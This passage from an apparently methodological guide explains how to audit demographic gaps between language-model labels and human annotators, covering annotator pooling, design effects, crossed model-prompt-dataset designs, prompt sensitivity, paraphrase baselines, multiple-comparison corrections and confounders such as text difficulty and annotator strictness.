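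That may be true, but a simpler explanation accounts for nearly all of the difference. Each comment had about 6.5 ratings from White annotators and, if the sample matched the population, about one from a Black annotator. An average of several ratings is less affected by individual quirks than a single rating is. POPQUORN's annotators agreed only weakly (0.29 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). At that level, the usual formula for the reliability of averages predicts that the correlation of 0.66 for White annotators would fall to about 0.42 with one rating per comment. Any model would seem to favour the largest group for the same reason. The auditor can avoid this by drawing the same number of ratings per text from each group, or by comparing the model with individual labels.

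The wording of a question can change the labels annotators give. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, asked the same workers two questions about the same tweets. The workers said tweets in African American English were offensive to them 26.9% of the time, and that such tweets could be offensive to anyone 42.5% of the time.

A shift of that size can reverse a gap in how well a model agrees with two groups. For example, a model might flag the worst 35 of 100 posts that everyone ranks in the same order of offensiveness. If annotators are asked "Is this offensive to you?", group A might flag the worst 20 and group B the worst 35, so the model matches A on 85 posts and B on all 100. If they are instead asked "Could this offend anyone?" and each group flags 15 more, the model matches A on all 100 and B on 85, although neither the model nor anyone's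 ranking has changed.

The DICES labels have a less obvious wording problem. A conversation counts as unsafe if the annotator answered yes to any of the 16 questions, one of which concerns endorsements of brands, celebrities or products. A model prompted only to judge whether a reply is safe would have no instruction to count a product recommendation as unsafe. To compare annotators and models on the same question, an auditor can use the answers to the individual questions, which Aroyo and colleagues released.

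### What a majority vote removes

Dataset builders often reduce several labels to one by taking the majority. Suppose ten people label a comment, eight from group A and two from group B. Both members of B call it an attack, and so do two members of A. The comment is labelled "not an attack" by six votes to four, and the label doesn't show that everyone in group B disagreed. A model that always matched A's majority would get a perfect score on such comments.

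Wulczyn and colleagues compared this method with recording the share of annotators who chose each label, so that a comment that seven of ten people call an attack gets 0.7. In all four designs they tested, classifiers trained on shares were slightly better even at predicting the majority label. Shares preserve disagreement, but they don't correct an unbalanced pool of annotators, because a group that makes up two of the ten still counts for only 20%. To correct the imbalance, the auditor needs each annotator's label and has to calculate results by annotator group.

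Using expert labels is also a choice about whose standard to apply. In DICES-350, a trust and safety expert's label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations, and in most of those cases the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe. A model tuned to match one set of labels would do badly against the other. An auditor can report results against both and state whose standard the organisation intends to enforce.

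### African American English

A classifier, a model that only assigns labels, learns whatever patterns its training labels contain. Sap, Card and colleagues provide the best-known example. They estimated the dialect of each tweet in two large collections labelled by crowd workers, using software that links words to the racial make-up of the places where people use them. In one collection of 24,783 tweets, the probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive".

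They then trained a classifier on those labels. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, it labelled 46.3% of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English that the software associated with White areas. Its accuracy was still higher on African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), probably because annotators had labelled most of those tweets offensive. An auditor who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better on African American English. On other tweets, it was about twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English, and 1.5 times as likely if the author identified as African American rather than White.

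Part of this gap could reflect a real difference between the tweets, since Sap, Card and colleagues assumed that neither dialect is more toxic on average. Their second experiment is better evidence that annotators contributed. They showed 1,351 tweets to workers, giving some no extra information and others either a note on the tweet's dialect or a prompt to consider the author's likely race. The share of tweets in African American English that workers called offensive to anyone was 42.5% with no extra information, 33.1% with the dialect note and 30.1% with the race prompt. Three-quarters of the workers who gave their race were White, and some may have held back to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figures aren't necessarily the true ones.

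Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*). An October 2026 review, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, still cites both 2019 studies as evidence on dialect.

Newer tests suggest that the problem persists, though they measure different things. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier, and found that it scored African American English 1.8 times as high as Standard American English for toxicity on average, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". Toxic-bert is older and much smaller than current language models, and a ratio of average scores doesn't show how many posts a website would delete. Ghimire makes a similar point, that a seemingly neutral cutoff turns a biased score into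 harm. For language models, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports the behaviour described in its title. Correcting a dialect isn't the same as flagging it, so a forum would still have to test whether its model wrongly deletes more posts written in African American English.

Current models can also pick up the bias without an annotator labelling tweets for them. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reviews studies in which automated quality and toxicity filters removed a disproportionate amount of African American English from pretraining text, leaving it in as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major collections. Reward models were also about 4% less accurate on texts in the dialect. If the filters learned from labels like those of 2019, the annotators' judgements have affected the pretraining text of later models as well as how older classifiers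 label posts.

### How much information the labels hold

POPQUORN's offensiveness set has 65 annotators whom Brown and colleagues class as non-white. Each labelled 50 comments, for a total of 3,250 labels. These provide less information than labels from 3,250 different people would, because one person's labels resemble one another. Someone who finds most things offensive, for example, will repeatedly disagree with a lenient model.

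Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If each person gives *m* labels and the correlation between two results from the same person is *ρ*, then

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

and the effective sample size is the number of labels divided by the design effect. With 50 labels each and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, and 3,250 / 3.45 is about 940. The same assumption gives very different results for other ways of collecting labels:

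| Annotators | Labels each | Total labels | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 50 | 3,250 | about 940 |
| 65 | 500 | 32,500 | about 1,250 |
| 325 | 10 | 3,250 | about 2,240 |
| 23 (the Black annotators kept in DICES-350) | 350 | 8,050 | about 440 |

Asking the same 65 people for ten times as many labels increases the effective sample by only a third, and no number of further labels from them could raise it above 1,300. Spreading the original 3,250 labels over 325 people more than doubles the effective sample. This also helps to explain why Movva and colleagues found such wide chance ranges in DICES.

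Correcting for the design effect can change a conclusion. Suppose a model agrees with about half of all labels, and agrees with the 197 White annotators 3 percentage points more often than with the other 65. Treating every label as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 2 points for the gap, so the gap looks real. With the design effect, the margin is about 3.7 points, and the gap could be zero.

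The correlation of 0.05 is only an assumption, and an auditor should estimate it from the data. At 0.10, the 3,250 labels would carry about as much information as 550 independent ones. The formula also ignores the similarity between labels on the same text, which can reduce the information further when there are few texts.

### Who is in the pool

Analysts may be tempted to merge groups when samples are small. Brown and colleagues divided race into white and non-white for a different reason, to find out whether models side with the majority. Merging groups gives a narrower margin of error but can hide the differences an auditor is looking for. In POPQUORN, Black annotators rated the same comment 0.29 points more offensive than White annotators did, and Hispanic annotators rated it 0.30 points less offensive. The average for a pool with equal numbers of Black and Hispanic annotators would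 differ from the White average by less than 0.01. A model that was too lenient for one group and too strict for the other could then appear to suit everybody.

"Non-white" also means different people in different datasets. In NLPositionality, about half the hate speech labels from volunteers who gave an ethnicity other than White came from Asian people, who could be from any country. POPQUORN's annotators are American and were chosen to resemble the US population. Brown and colleagues find that models are closer to non-white annotators in NLPositionality but to white annotators in POPQUORN. Part of this reversal may come from the difference in who is counted as non-white.

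The "non-white" group in the NLPositionality pool may include people who never stated an ethnicity. Brown and colleagues count 766 non-white annotators, 296 white ones and only 19 who gave no answer. In Santy and colleagues' table, however, the ethnic groups add up to about 3,100 of 5,005 labels, and White volunteers gave 1,831 of those. The difference may instead arise because volunteers who joined later were very different. An auditor could check the released data for people with no stated ethnicity before relying on the "non-white" category.

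Even when labels are separated by group, annotators within a group can differ. In the smaller study in *Annotators with Attitudes*, 641 people rated 15 posts, five of them hostile to Black people. Black annotators rated those five slightly more offensive than White annotators did, a difference equivalent to a correlation of about 0.1. The ratings had a stronger correlation, −0.51, with annotators' scores on a scale of racist beliefs. Race therefore only weakly predicted how someone would rate these posts, and a group's average depends heavily on which of its members the researchers recruit.

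Aroyo and colleagues avoided much of the pooling problem by aiming for equal numbers of annotators in 12 combinations of age and race, rather than matching the population. After removing 19 people for careless work, they had between 21 and 25 annotators in each of four racial groups, plus 13 multiracial annotators. That is enough to analyse the groups separately, but a group of 23 has an effective sample of about 440, which is too small to detect small gaps. An auditor who can commission new labels should recruit more people from the smaller groups and give each of them fewer texts. An auditor who has only existing data can still pool groups, after checking that the main groups in the pool differ from the comparison group in the same direction.

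## Crossing models, prompts and datasets

An auditor with labelled data from several sources can find out whether a demographic gap depends on the model, the prompt or the dataset. Every candidate model labels every text under every prompt, and the auditor computes the gap for each combination of the three. Statisticians call this a crossed design and each combination a cell. Three models, three prompts and four datasets make 36 cells.

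Within one dataset, the texts and the annotators' labels are the same for every model, so they can't explain why two models have different gaps. The four early studies that disagreed about which groups models favour took their labels from one dataset per task, so none could test whether a gap would persist on different data.

### A worked table

Suppose three models label the texts in three datasets. The gap is a model's agreement with group A minus its agreement with group B, in percentage points, averaged over the prompts. The gaps below are invented.

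| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Dataset average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | +4 | +5 | +3 | +4 |
| Dataset 2 | −4 | −3 | −5 | −4 |
| Dataset 3 | +1 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Model average | +0.33 | +0.67 | 0 | +0.33 |

The gap changes by 2 points along any row and by 8 points down any column, where it favours A in one dataset and B in another.

Analysis of variance measures how much of the variation in the gaps comes from the datasets and how much from the models. The average of all nine gaps is 0.33. The auditor squares each gap's distance from that average and adds up the squares, which gives a total variation of 104. Replacing each gap with the average for its dataset and repeating the calculation gives 98, so the datasets account for about 94% of the variation. The same calculation with the model averages gives 0.67, which is under 1%. The remaining 5% comes from particular pairings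 of model and dataset, and from chance.

The model averages all lie between 0 and +0.67, so an audit that published one figure per model would suggest that all three treat the groups alike. But an organisation whose texts and readers resemble those of dataset 2 would have a gap of 3 to 5 points whichever model it chose.

The percentages can also mislead. If every gap were a tenth of its size, the datasets would still account for 94% of the variation, although the largest gap would be only half a point. The same would be true if every gap were 10 points higher, although every model would then favour group A everywhere. An auditor therefore has to publish the gap in each cell along with the percentages.

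Chance is harder to rule out, because it can affect all three models at once. The models face the same annotators, so if dataset 1 happened to recruit unusually strict members of group B, the gap would shift in the same direction for all three. Datasets account for 94% of the variation, compared with an average of 25% in a table of nine independent random numbers, but that comparison assumes that chance acts separately on each cell. One check is to split each dataset's annotators at random into two halves and compute the table for each half. If a dataset's gap changes sign between the halves, the dataset has too few annotators to support any conclusion about its gap.

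### Reading the pattern

| Pattern in the cells | Reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The gap changes with the dataset and is similar across models | Dataset-specific | Which dataset's texts and annotators are closest to the intended use |
| The gap changes with the model on the same data and prompt | Model-specific | Whether each model keeps its gap on a second dataset |
| The gap changes with the wording for the same model and data | Prompt-specific | Whether the wordings ask the same question as the annotators answered |
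| The gap has the same direction in every cell | Shared | Whether it persists with other recruiters, other kinds of text and models from other developers |

The best candidate for a shared gap is the one between White and Black annotators. It had the same direction in all five offensive-language datasets that Alipour and colleagues compared, which contain about 220,000 annotations in total. The cause is still unclear, since models may share a bias because they learned from similar text.

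*RupeeBias* (2026) audited the economic guidance that models give to Indian users and found that the identities favoured depended on the model. It scored each model on the average size of its gaps and on whether it ranked the same identities highest in each prompt setting. Claude Opus 4.7 had moderate gaps but the most consistent ranking. A model with larger gaps that favoured a different group each time would score worse on size, but it wouldn't repeatedly disadvantage the same people. Switching from English to Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, changed both the size of the gaps and the ranking.

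A pattern can also depend on how the prompt reveals someone's group. Tonneau, Fraiberger and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent models 14.8 million prompts in which people asked for advice and signalled their race or gender through different cues. Cues for the same group changed the answers in ways that only partly overlapped, and the size and direction of the gaps between groups depended on the cue. An auditor who tests only one cue might therefore call a gap model-specific when another cue would reverse it.

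Patterns can combine. For example, model X might have a gap only under prompt 1 and model Y only under prompt 2. No single label fits that case, so the auditor should report results for each pairing of model and prompt that the organisation might use.

### Three models, three prompts, four tasks

Brown and colleagues ran the crossed test that most directly supports the dataset-specific reading. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts for four tasks: toxicity in the NLPositionality texts, offensiveness and politeness in POPQUORN, and toxicity in Wikipedia comments. Each model labelled each text under three prompts, which produced 75,223 labels. They compared these with the labels of individual annotators, grouped by gender, by race (white or non-white) and by education.

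They analysed the comparisons with logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of agreement. The odds are the chance that the model and annotator agree divided by the chance that they don't, so agreement of 60% means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. In simplified form, the regression for one dataset is

log(odds of agreement) = *a* + *b* × group + *c* × model + *d* × prompt + *e* × label entropy

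where *b* is the demographic gap and label entropy measures how much the annotators disagreed about the text. They also ran a separate regression for each pairing of model and dataset, which gives a gap for each model.

Within a dataset, the demographic gaps mostly ran in the same direction for all three models, but the direction changed between datasets. For example, the racial gap reversed between NLPositionality and POPQUORN. Label entropy predicted agreement far better than any demographic factor, and leaving it out hardly changed the demographic results. The choice of model was the next strongest predictor, followed by the prompt, but neither had a consistent effect. Llama, for example, agreed with annotators less often than GPT-4o mini on three tasks and more often on offensiveness.

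That comparison of models is about agreement with everyone, the *c* in the equation, but an auditor could easily mistake it for a result about gaps. Suppose model X agrees with group A 70% of the time and group B 60%, while model Y agrees with them 80% and 70% of the time. Model Y matches both groups better, but the gap is 10 points for both models. To test whether the gap changes with the model, the auditor has to add a group × model term to the equation. Its coefficient is the difference between the models' gaps on the log-odds scale. Readers can compare the separate regressions by eye in Brown and colleagues' figure, but this gives only a rough idea of that difference, without its margin of error.

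### What 0.46 to 0.55 means

Brown and colleagues summarise the size of the gaps as a range of probabilities of agreement, from 0.46 to 0.55, across all demographic groups. A reader could take this to mean that models agreed with annotators about half the time. That would be no better than tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question, and it would be odd for four different tasks, two of them on five-point scales, to all come so close to 50%.

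The numbers make more sense as converted regression coefficients. The paper's figure compares each group with a reference group, and the formula 1/(1 + e^−*b*) converts any coefficient *b* to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no gap. A value of 0.55 corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, so the odds that the model agrees with a group are 22% higher than for the reference group. If the model agrees with the reference group 60% of the time, the other group's odds are 1.5 × 1.22 = 1.83, or about 65% agreement. At the other end, 0.46 is an odds ratio of 0.85, which would lower 60% to about 56%.

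If this interpretation is right, the largest gaps are about 5 points in one direction and 4 in the other, for models that agree with people around 60% of the time. The same odds ratio makes less difference when agreement is higher, adding less than 2 points at 90%. Brown and colleagues say gaps of this size are not large, and many researchers labelling emails for politeness would accept that. An organisation that acts on each label has to compare a 5-point gap with the threshold in its own plan, and convert the gap first if that threshold is about authors and deletions.

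### How well the conclusion holds up

Brown and colleagues' test supports the dataset-specific interpretation for the three models it covers, but several features of its design limit how far this result generalizes.

The models all date from 2024, when GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash were already small, low-priced versions. The prompts are close paraphrases. One toxicity prompt contains the instruction to "carefully read the text provided below" and answer yes or no, and another contains the instruction to "Perform data annotation by determining if the text is toxic or not". None defines toxicity or mentions any group. A finding that such prompts matter little is evidence that small changes in phrasing have little effect, but a prompt containing a website's own rules could still change the gap. All the texts are in English, and merged categories such as non-white can hide groups whose gaps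 point in opposite directions.

The confidence intervals may also be too narrow. In POPQUORN's offensiveness set, 262 annotators each labelled 50 comments, giving 13,100 human labels. Pairing each with nine model labels gives nearly 118,000 comparisons, but they still come from only 262 people. In the extreme case where all nine model labels for a comment were the same, the nine comparisons would carry no more information than one, and treating them as independent would make the margin of error three times too small. Ignoring the similarity among each person's labels would make it smaller still. It isn't clear whether the paper's intervals account for either problem. The usual remedy is to cluster the standard errors by annotator, which allows for correlation among all of a person's comparisons.

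With unclustered standard errors, the estimates would still show mostly small gaps. But the claim that gaps change direction between datasets would be weakened, because it depends on the gaps being real, and some that look statistically significant might not be.

Some of the Wikipedia counts don't match. With three models and three prompts, each text should have nine model labels, so the 2,095 comments in the sample should have 18,855. The paper reports 25,678, which would take about 2,853 comments. The larger count fits the paper's total of 75,223 labels better, because the other three datasets would have 49,653 at nine per text, leaving 25,570 for Wikipedia. Anyone relying on the Wikipedia result should check these numbers in the latest version of the paper.

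Brown and colleagues state many of the limits themselves. They tested four datasets and three models in English, other models might behave differently, and developers can update closed models so that a result no longer holds. They add that the developers' safety training, which they can't see, could explain some of the results. They also say the results varied too much to provide "clear evidence regarding bias in large language models on subjective annotation tasks". This much more cautious statement summarizes the evidence better than their closing claim that researchers can use model labels "without substantial representational harms".

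A later study, *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026), gives the opposite reading some support, though in a different kind of task. The researchers had two copies of the same model discuss questions from fairness benchmarks. One copy had an assigned identity, such as a Black physician, and the other had none. When the two disagreed, the researchers recorded how often each switched to the other's answer. Across 8 million transcripts, each model had its own pattern of reacting to identity, and the pattern recurred on different benchmarks. Deferring more often to some identities isn't the same as labeling comments as one group would, so both studies could be right. But the later study's results are a reason not to assume that gaps are always dataset-specific.

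### How far small edits move a measurement

Brown and colleagues tested near-identical prompts, so their results don't show how much a slightly larger edit would matter. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, studied this for gender. They gave six open models descriptions such as "There is a person with" a moustache or long hair, and recorded the probability each model gave to "he", "she" and "they". They then varied whether the prompt contained an instruction and whether it mentioned gender. For example, they might put "Complete the following description while inferring the described person's gender" before the description.

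To measure the change, they added up the absolute differences between the two sets of pronoun probabilities and halved the sum. If "he", "she" and "they" start at 60%, 30% and 10% and move to 40%, 30% and 30%, the score is half of 20 + 0 + 20 percentage points, or 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For most of the six models the average was about 0.5, so the edits moved about half of the probability from one pronoun to another. Mentioning gender usually had more effect than adding an instruction, although Llama 3.1 8B was an exception. Probability moved mostly from "he" to "they".

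Gao and Kreiss also reran two published bias tests with small additions. In one test, a model chooses between two gendered endings, such as whether women or men prefer to study a subject. Gao and Kreiss put the words "Gender Bias Test:" in front of each question and changed nothing else. A score of 0 means that the model leans neither way.

| Model | First set, original | First set, with label | Second set, original | Second set, with label |
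|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-base | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.42 | −0.10 | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.17 |

Adding three words to the prompt cut most of the scores by 70% or more and left Flan-T5-large leaning slightly the other way. The order of the models by absolute score hardly changed, though. In the first set it is base, large, xxl, xl both with and without the label, and in the second only large and xl change places. An auditor would therefore get much the same answer from either prompt about which of these models is least biased, but could report a score of 0.80 or 0.19 for Flan-T5-xxl depending on the prompt.

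The label reveals the purpose of the test, so it isn't a neutral paraphrase. Gao and Kreiss suggest that models learn from training text how people write when bias is the subject, and imitate it. They see no need to assume that the models know they are being tested. Whatever the mechanism, an auditor whose prompt mentions fairness or gender when real users' prompts wouldn't will probably measure a more neutral model than users will get. These are old, open models and the task is choosing pronouns, so the effect sizes won't carry over to toxicity labels.

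Newer models' answers also change with wording that doesn't mention bias. *BiAxisBias* (2026) asked eight models about 200 statements each, using five equivalent versions of the question. The answer changed at least once in 17.1% of the 1,600 model-statement pairs, and each model's bias score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points. The ranking was again steadier than the scores. GPT-OSS 20B came first under every wording, though Claude ranged from third to sixth and DeepSeek from fourth to seventh.

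Tang and colleagues found much less stable rankings. Before their conversation experiment, they tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on two fairness benchmarks. They varied only the format, using 11 ways of presenting the answer options and two orders for the answer and its explanation, and ran each of the 22 combinations five times. In the categories they plotted, models often moved through the full range of ranks. Each ranking covered a single category of 200 or 250 questions, whereas *BiAxisBias* ranked its models on all its statements together. Models with similar scores can also swap places after a small change.

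For each model and category, Tang and colleagues used the arithmetic in the worked table to calculate how much of the variation in the bias score came from the format. The median share was between 55% and 90%, depending on the score. Only the format and random differences between runs could vary within each calculation, so these shares don't show whether format matters more than the model or the dataset. Even 22 formats with no effect would account for about 19% of the variation on average, because random differences between their average scores count towards the share.

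Some of the paper's more dramatic figures need similar care. For questions about physical appearance, GLM 4.7 Flash's most biased score was 57 times the size of its least biased one and had the opposite sign, but the two scores were +0.122 and −0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. They show that the measured bias can vanish when the format changes, which matters, but not that a strong bias in one direction became a strong bias in the other.

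### Finding the noise floor

An auditor who swaps "he" for "she" in a prompt and sees answers change can't assume that gender caused the changes if any edit would change some answers. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this on 919 medical exam questions about patients. DeepSeek-R1's answer changed 14.9% of the time when they changed the patient's gender and 14.1% of the time when they reworded one sentence but kept the gender the same, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When they applied the same comparison to an earlier study that reported sensitivity to patients' gender and style of writing, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant.

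They match the paraphrase to the demographic edit so that both change about the same share of the words. This is sensible, because a paraphrase that changed more words would probably change more answers and make the demographic edit look harmless by comparison.

However, the rate at which answers change doesn't show the direction of the changes. Suppose an edit alters 14% of answers. If half of those changes favour women and half go against them, the average outcome for women stays the same. If 11% of answers move against women and 3% in their favour, women lose 8 percentage points, but the rate is still 14%. Yang and colleagues therefore also estimate direction, and they found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies. A paraphrase test is good at exposing false alarms, but an auditor who counts only changed answers can miss a real gap.

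The choice of baseline affects the result too. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) compared how often models changed their judgements after a demographic edit and after the same prompt was repeated. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 5.41% of its judgements after the edits and 1.33% on repetition, a difference the researchers attributed to systematic unfairness. DeepSeek-R1 changed 10.88% and 9.00%, so most of its changes could be random. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed 10.57% after the edits and none on repetition, but it might have changed just as many after any rewording.

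*BiAxisBias* shows why the two baselines differ. Across three identical calls, 6.3% of the answers changed, compared with an average of 10.5% across three different wordings. Repeating a prompt measures only the model's randomness, while paraphrasing it also measures the model's sensitivity to wording, so a paraphrase is the stricter comparison.

The forum's auditor could build both into the crossed design by using four prompts: the owners' draft, two paraphrases of it, and a version that replaces "toxic" with the forum's rule against personal abuse. Running the draft twice would show how much the results vary by chance, and the paraphrases would show how much they vary with wording. If the fourth prompt changes the gap by more than the paraphrases do, the new definition is the likely reason.

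### Many comparisons and missing significance

A crossed design tests for many gaps, and some are likely to look real by chance. Three models, four datasets and three demographic divisions make 36 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, each has a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no true gap. If there were no true gaps and the 36 comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^36, or 84%.

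The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 36 comparisons, a gap is significant only if its p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance, is below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, but it discards many real gaps.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Tang and colleagues use, instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/*m*, the second with 0.05 × 2/*m* and so on, where *m* is the number of comparisons. Every gap up to the last p-value that falls below its threshold counts as significant. Suppose that ten comparisons give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018, 0.030 and five above 0.2. Without correction, five gaps are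 significant. With Benjamini-Hochberg, the first four are, since 0.018 is below 0.020 but 0.030 is above 0.025. With Bonferroni, only the first is.

The right correction for an audit depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. An auditor who will publicly accuse a supplier of bias has reason to be strict, while one screening for gaps to investigate further can accept some false alarms. A strict correction makes every gap harder to detect, so it is a poor basis for declaring a model fair. With the forum's wrongful deletion rates of 3% and 2%, an auditor needed about 3,800 posts per group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap in a single comparison. A Bonferroni correction for 36 comparisons raises that to about 7,900.

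"Not significant" means only that the data can't rule out a gap of zero. They may not be able to rule out a large gap either. The auditor should look at the confidence interval, the range of gaps that the data are compatible with, and compare it with the size of gap that the plan says would matter. If that is 3 points, four results could look like this:

| Gap | 95% confidence interval | Significant? | Conclusion |
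|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | +1 to +7 | Yes | A gap exists, and it may or may not exceed 3 points |
| +4 | −1 to +9 | No | Unsettled: the gap could be zero or three times the threshold |
| +1 | +0.4 to +1.6 | Yes | A gap exists but is too small to matter |
| +0.5 | −1 to +2 | No | Any gap is too small to matter |

The second and fourth results are both "not significant", but only the fourth supports a claim that the model has no gap worth acting on. Movva and colleagues had a result like the second. They judged their 39,200 ratings too few to settle whether GPT-4 favours any group, where a less careful audit would have reported finding no disparity.

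The same mistake can create a false pattern across models. If model X has a gap of 4 points with a margin of error of 3, and model Y has a gap of 3 points with a margin of 3.5, only X's gap is significant. An auditor might therefore call it model-specific and recommend Y. But the gaps differ by only 1 point, and the margin of error on that difference would be 4.6 if the errors were independent. Before calling a gap model-specific, the auditor should test the difference directly, either with the group × model term or by resampling the annotators and recomputing both gaps each time. Resampling also takes advantage of the crossed design, in which the same annotators are used for both models, so much of the error is common to both gaps and cancels in the difference.

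## Separating group effects from difficult texts and strict annotators

Resampling the annotators shows whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, but not whether group membership explains it. One group may have labelled harder texts, or its recruits may include more people who are quick to take offence. Difficulty and strictness are then confounders, meaning that they vary with both group membership and agreement, so they can create or hide a gap.

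### Who labelled which texts

Suppose a model agrees with annotators in every group on 90% of easy texts and 55% of hard ones. In dataset 1, easy texts make up 80% of what group X labelled and 50% of what group Y labelled. Agreement with X is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 55% = 83%, and agreement with Y is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 55% = 72.5%. In dataset 2, easy texts make up more of what Y labelled than of what X labelled.

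| | Easy texts | Hard texts | Dataset 1 overall | Dataset 2 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 90% | 55% | 83% | 72.5% |
| Group Y | 90% | 55% | 72.5% | 83% |

An auditor who saw only the last two columns would report a 10.5-point bias that reverses between datasets, even though the model treats the groups alike. The gap disappears when the auditor compares the groups separately on easy texts and on hard texts.

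Uneven assignment can't cause a gap if both groups label the same texts, as in DICES-350. It is a bigger risk when annotators choose their own tasks or when each text has only two or three labels.

Having both groups label the same texts doesn't remove differences in strictness, though. Suppose the model flags 40 of 100 posts. A strict annotator flags the same 40 and matches the model on all 100, while a lenient one flags only the worst 20 and matches it on 80. If 70% of the annotators recruited from X are strict and 30% of those from Y, agreement is 94% with X and 86% with Y, even though the model matches strict annotators equally well in both groups.

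Rasch measurement, a method from educational testing, can estimate strictness directly. For yes-or-no labels, its basic form is

log(odds that a person flags a text) = offensiveness of the text − threshold of the person

Under the Rasch model, if a text has an offensiveness of 1, a strict person with a threshold of 0 flags it 73% of the time and a lenient person with a threshold of 2 flags it 27% of the time. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applied this model to language models as well as people. Scores based only on language models ranked 5,990 comments in nearly the same order as scores based only on humans (a correlation of 0.92). Across 34 language models, those that scored higher on a general capability index also tended to rate more severely (a correlation of 0.52). Upgrading to a stronger model may therefore increase agreement with strict annotators, and with whichever group has more of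 them.

### Label entropy

To adjust for difficulty, the auditor needs a measure of it. The usual choice is label entropy, which is 0 when all annotators agree about a text and 1 when they split evenly. Brown and colleagues use this formula:

label entropy = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*) / log *n*

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of annotators who chose label *x*, and *n* is the number of labels they could choose from. If eight of ten people call a comment toxic and two don't, the sum is −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72. With two possible labels, log₂ *n* is 1, so the entropy is 0.72.

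| Split among ten annotators | Label entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 0 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.47 |
| 8 to 2 | 0.72 |
| 7 to 3 | 0.88 |
| 5 to 5 | 1 |

If one annotator in ten disagrees with the rest, the text scores almost halfway up the scale. Brown and colleagues describe *n* as the total number of labels, which could also mean the ten labels the comment received. An even split would then score only 0.30, so an auditor should state which *n* they used.

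Entropy can mislead on a rating scale because it ignores the distance between ratings. On a five-point scale, a text that half the annotators rate 1 and half rate 5 has an entropy of 0.43, the same as a text they split evenly between 3 and 4. Entropy also depends on the number of labels. A text with one label always scores 0, so the many posts in Measuring Hate Speech with a single label would all look easy.

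Brown and colleagues concluded that models and people struggle with similar texts because entropy predicted agreement so well in their regressions. But much of the relationship between entropy and agreement is arithmetic. When annotators split 5 to 5, the model matches half of them whichever label it gives, and when they split 8 to 2, it matches 80% or 20%. Even a model that always chose the majority label would agree with fewer people on high-entropy texts. How well entropy predicts agreement is therefore little evidence of whether demographic gaps exist.

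### Adjusting for three confounders at once

Alipour and colleagues made the broadest attempt to separate group effects from confounders. They used 219,359 labels from five of the datasets described earlier: Annotators with Attitudes, Measuring Hate Speech, NLPositionality, POPQUORN's offensiveness set and the Social Bias Inference Corpus. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the small open model Solar 10.7B answered the same questions as the human annotators and gave a short explanation.

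Their July 2025 published version differs slightly from the November 2024 preprint, which covered only GPT-4o mini and Gemini. The lowest correlation between a model and the annotators as a whole fell from 0.4 to about 0.2, because Solar did badly on NLPositionality. The main regression results are the same in both versions.

The regressions predict whether a model gives exactly the same label as a given annotator, which happened about 60% of the time. The simpler regression includes the annotator's gender and ethnicity and the dataset. The fuller one adds three confounders and the annotator's own label, which accounts for models' tendency to call texts offensive. The last column shows the results for GPT-4o mini.

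| Confounder | How they measured it | Change in the odds of agreement when it rises by two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | How evenly the text's labels spread over the options | −83% |
| Annotator sensitivity | The annotator's rank, from least to most offended, among those who labelled the text | +65% |
| Agreement within the group | How close the annotator's label is to the average for their ethnic group or gender | +29% (ethnicity), +23% (gender) |

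Alipour and colleagues measure difficulty as the negative Kullback-Leibler divergence of the labels from a uniform distribution. This is label entropy on a different scale, because it equals the unnormalised entropy minus the logarithm of the number of options.

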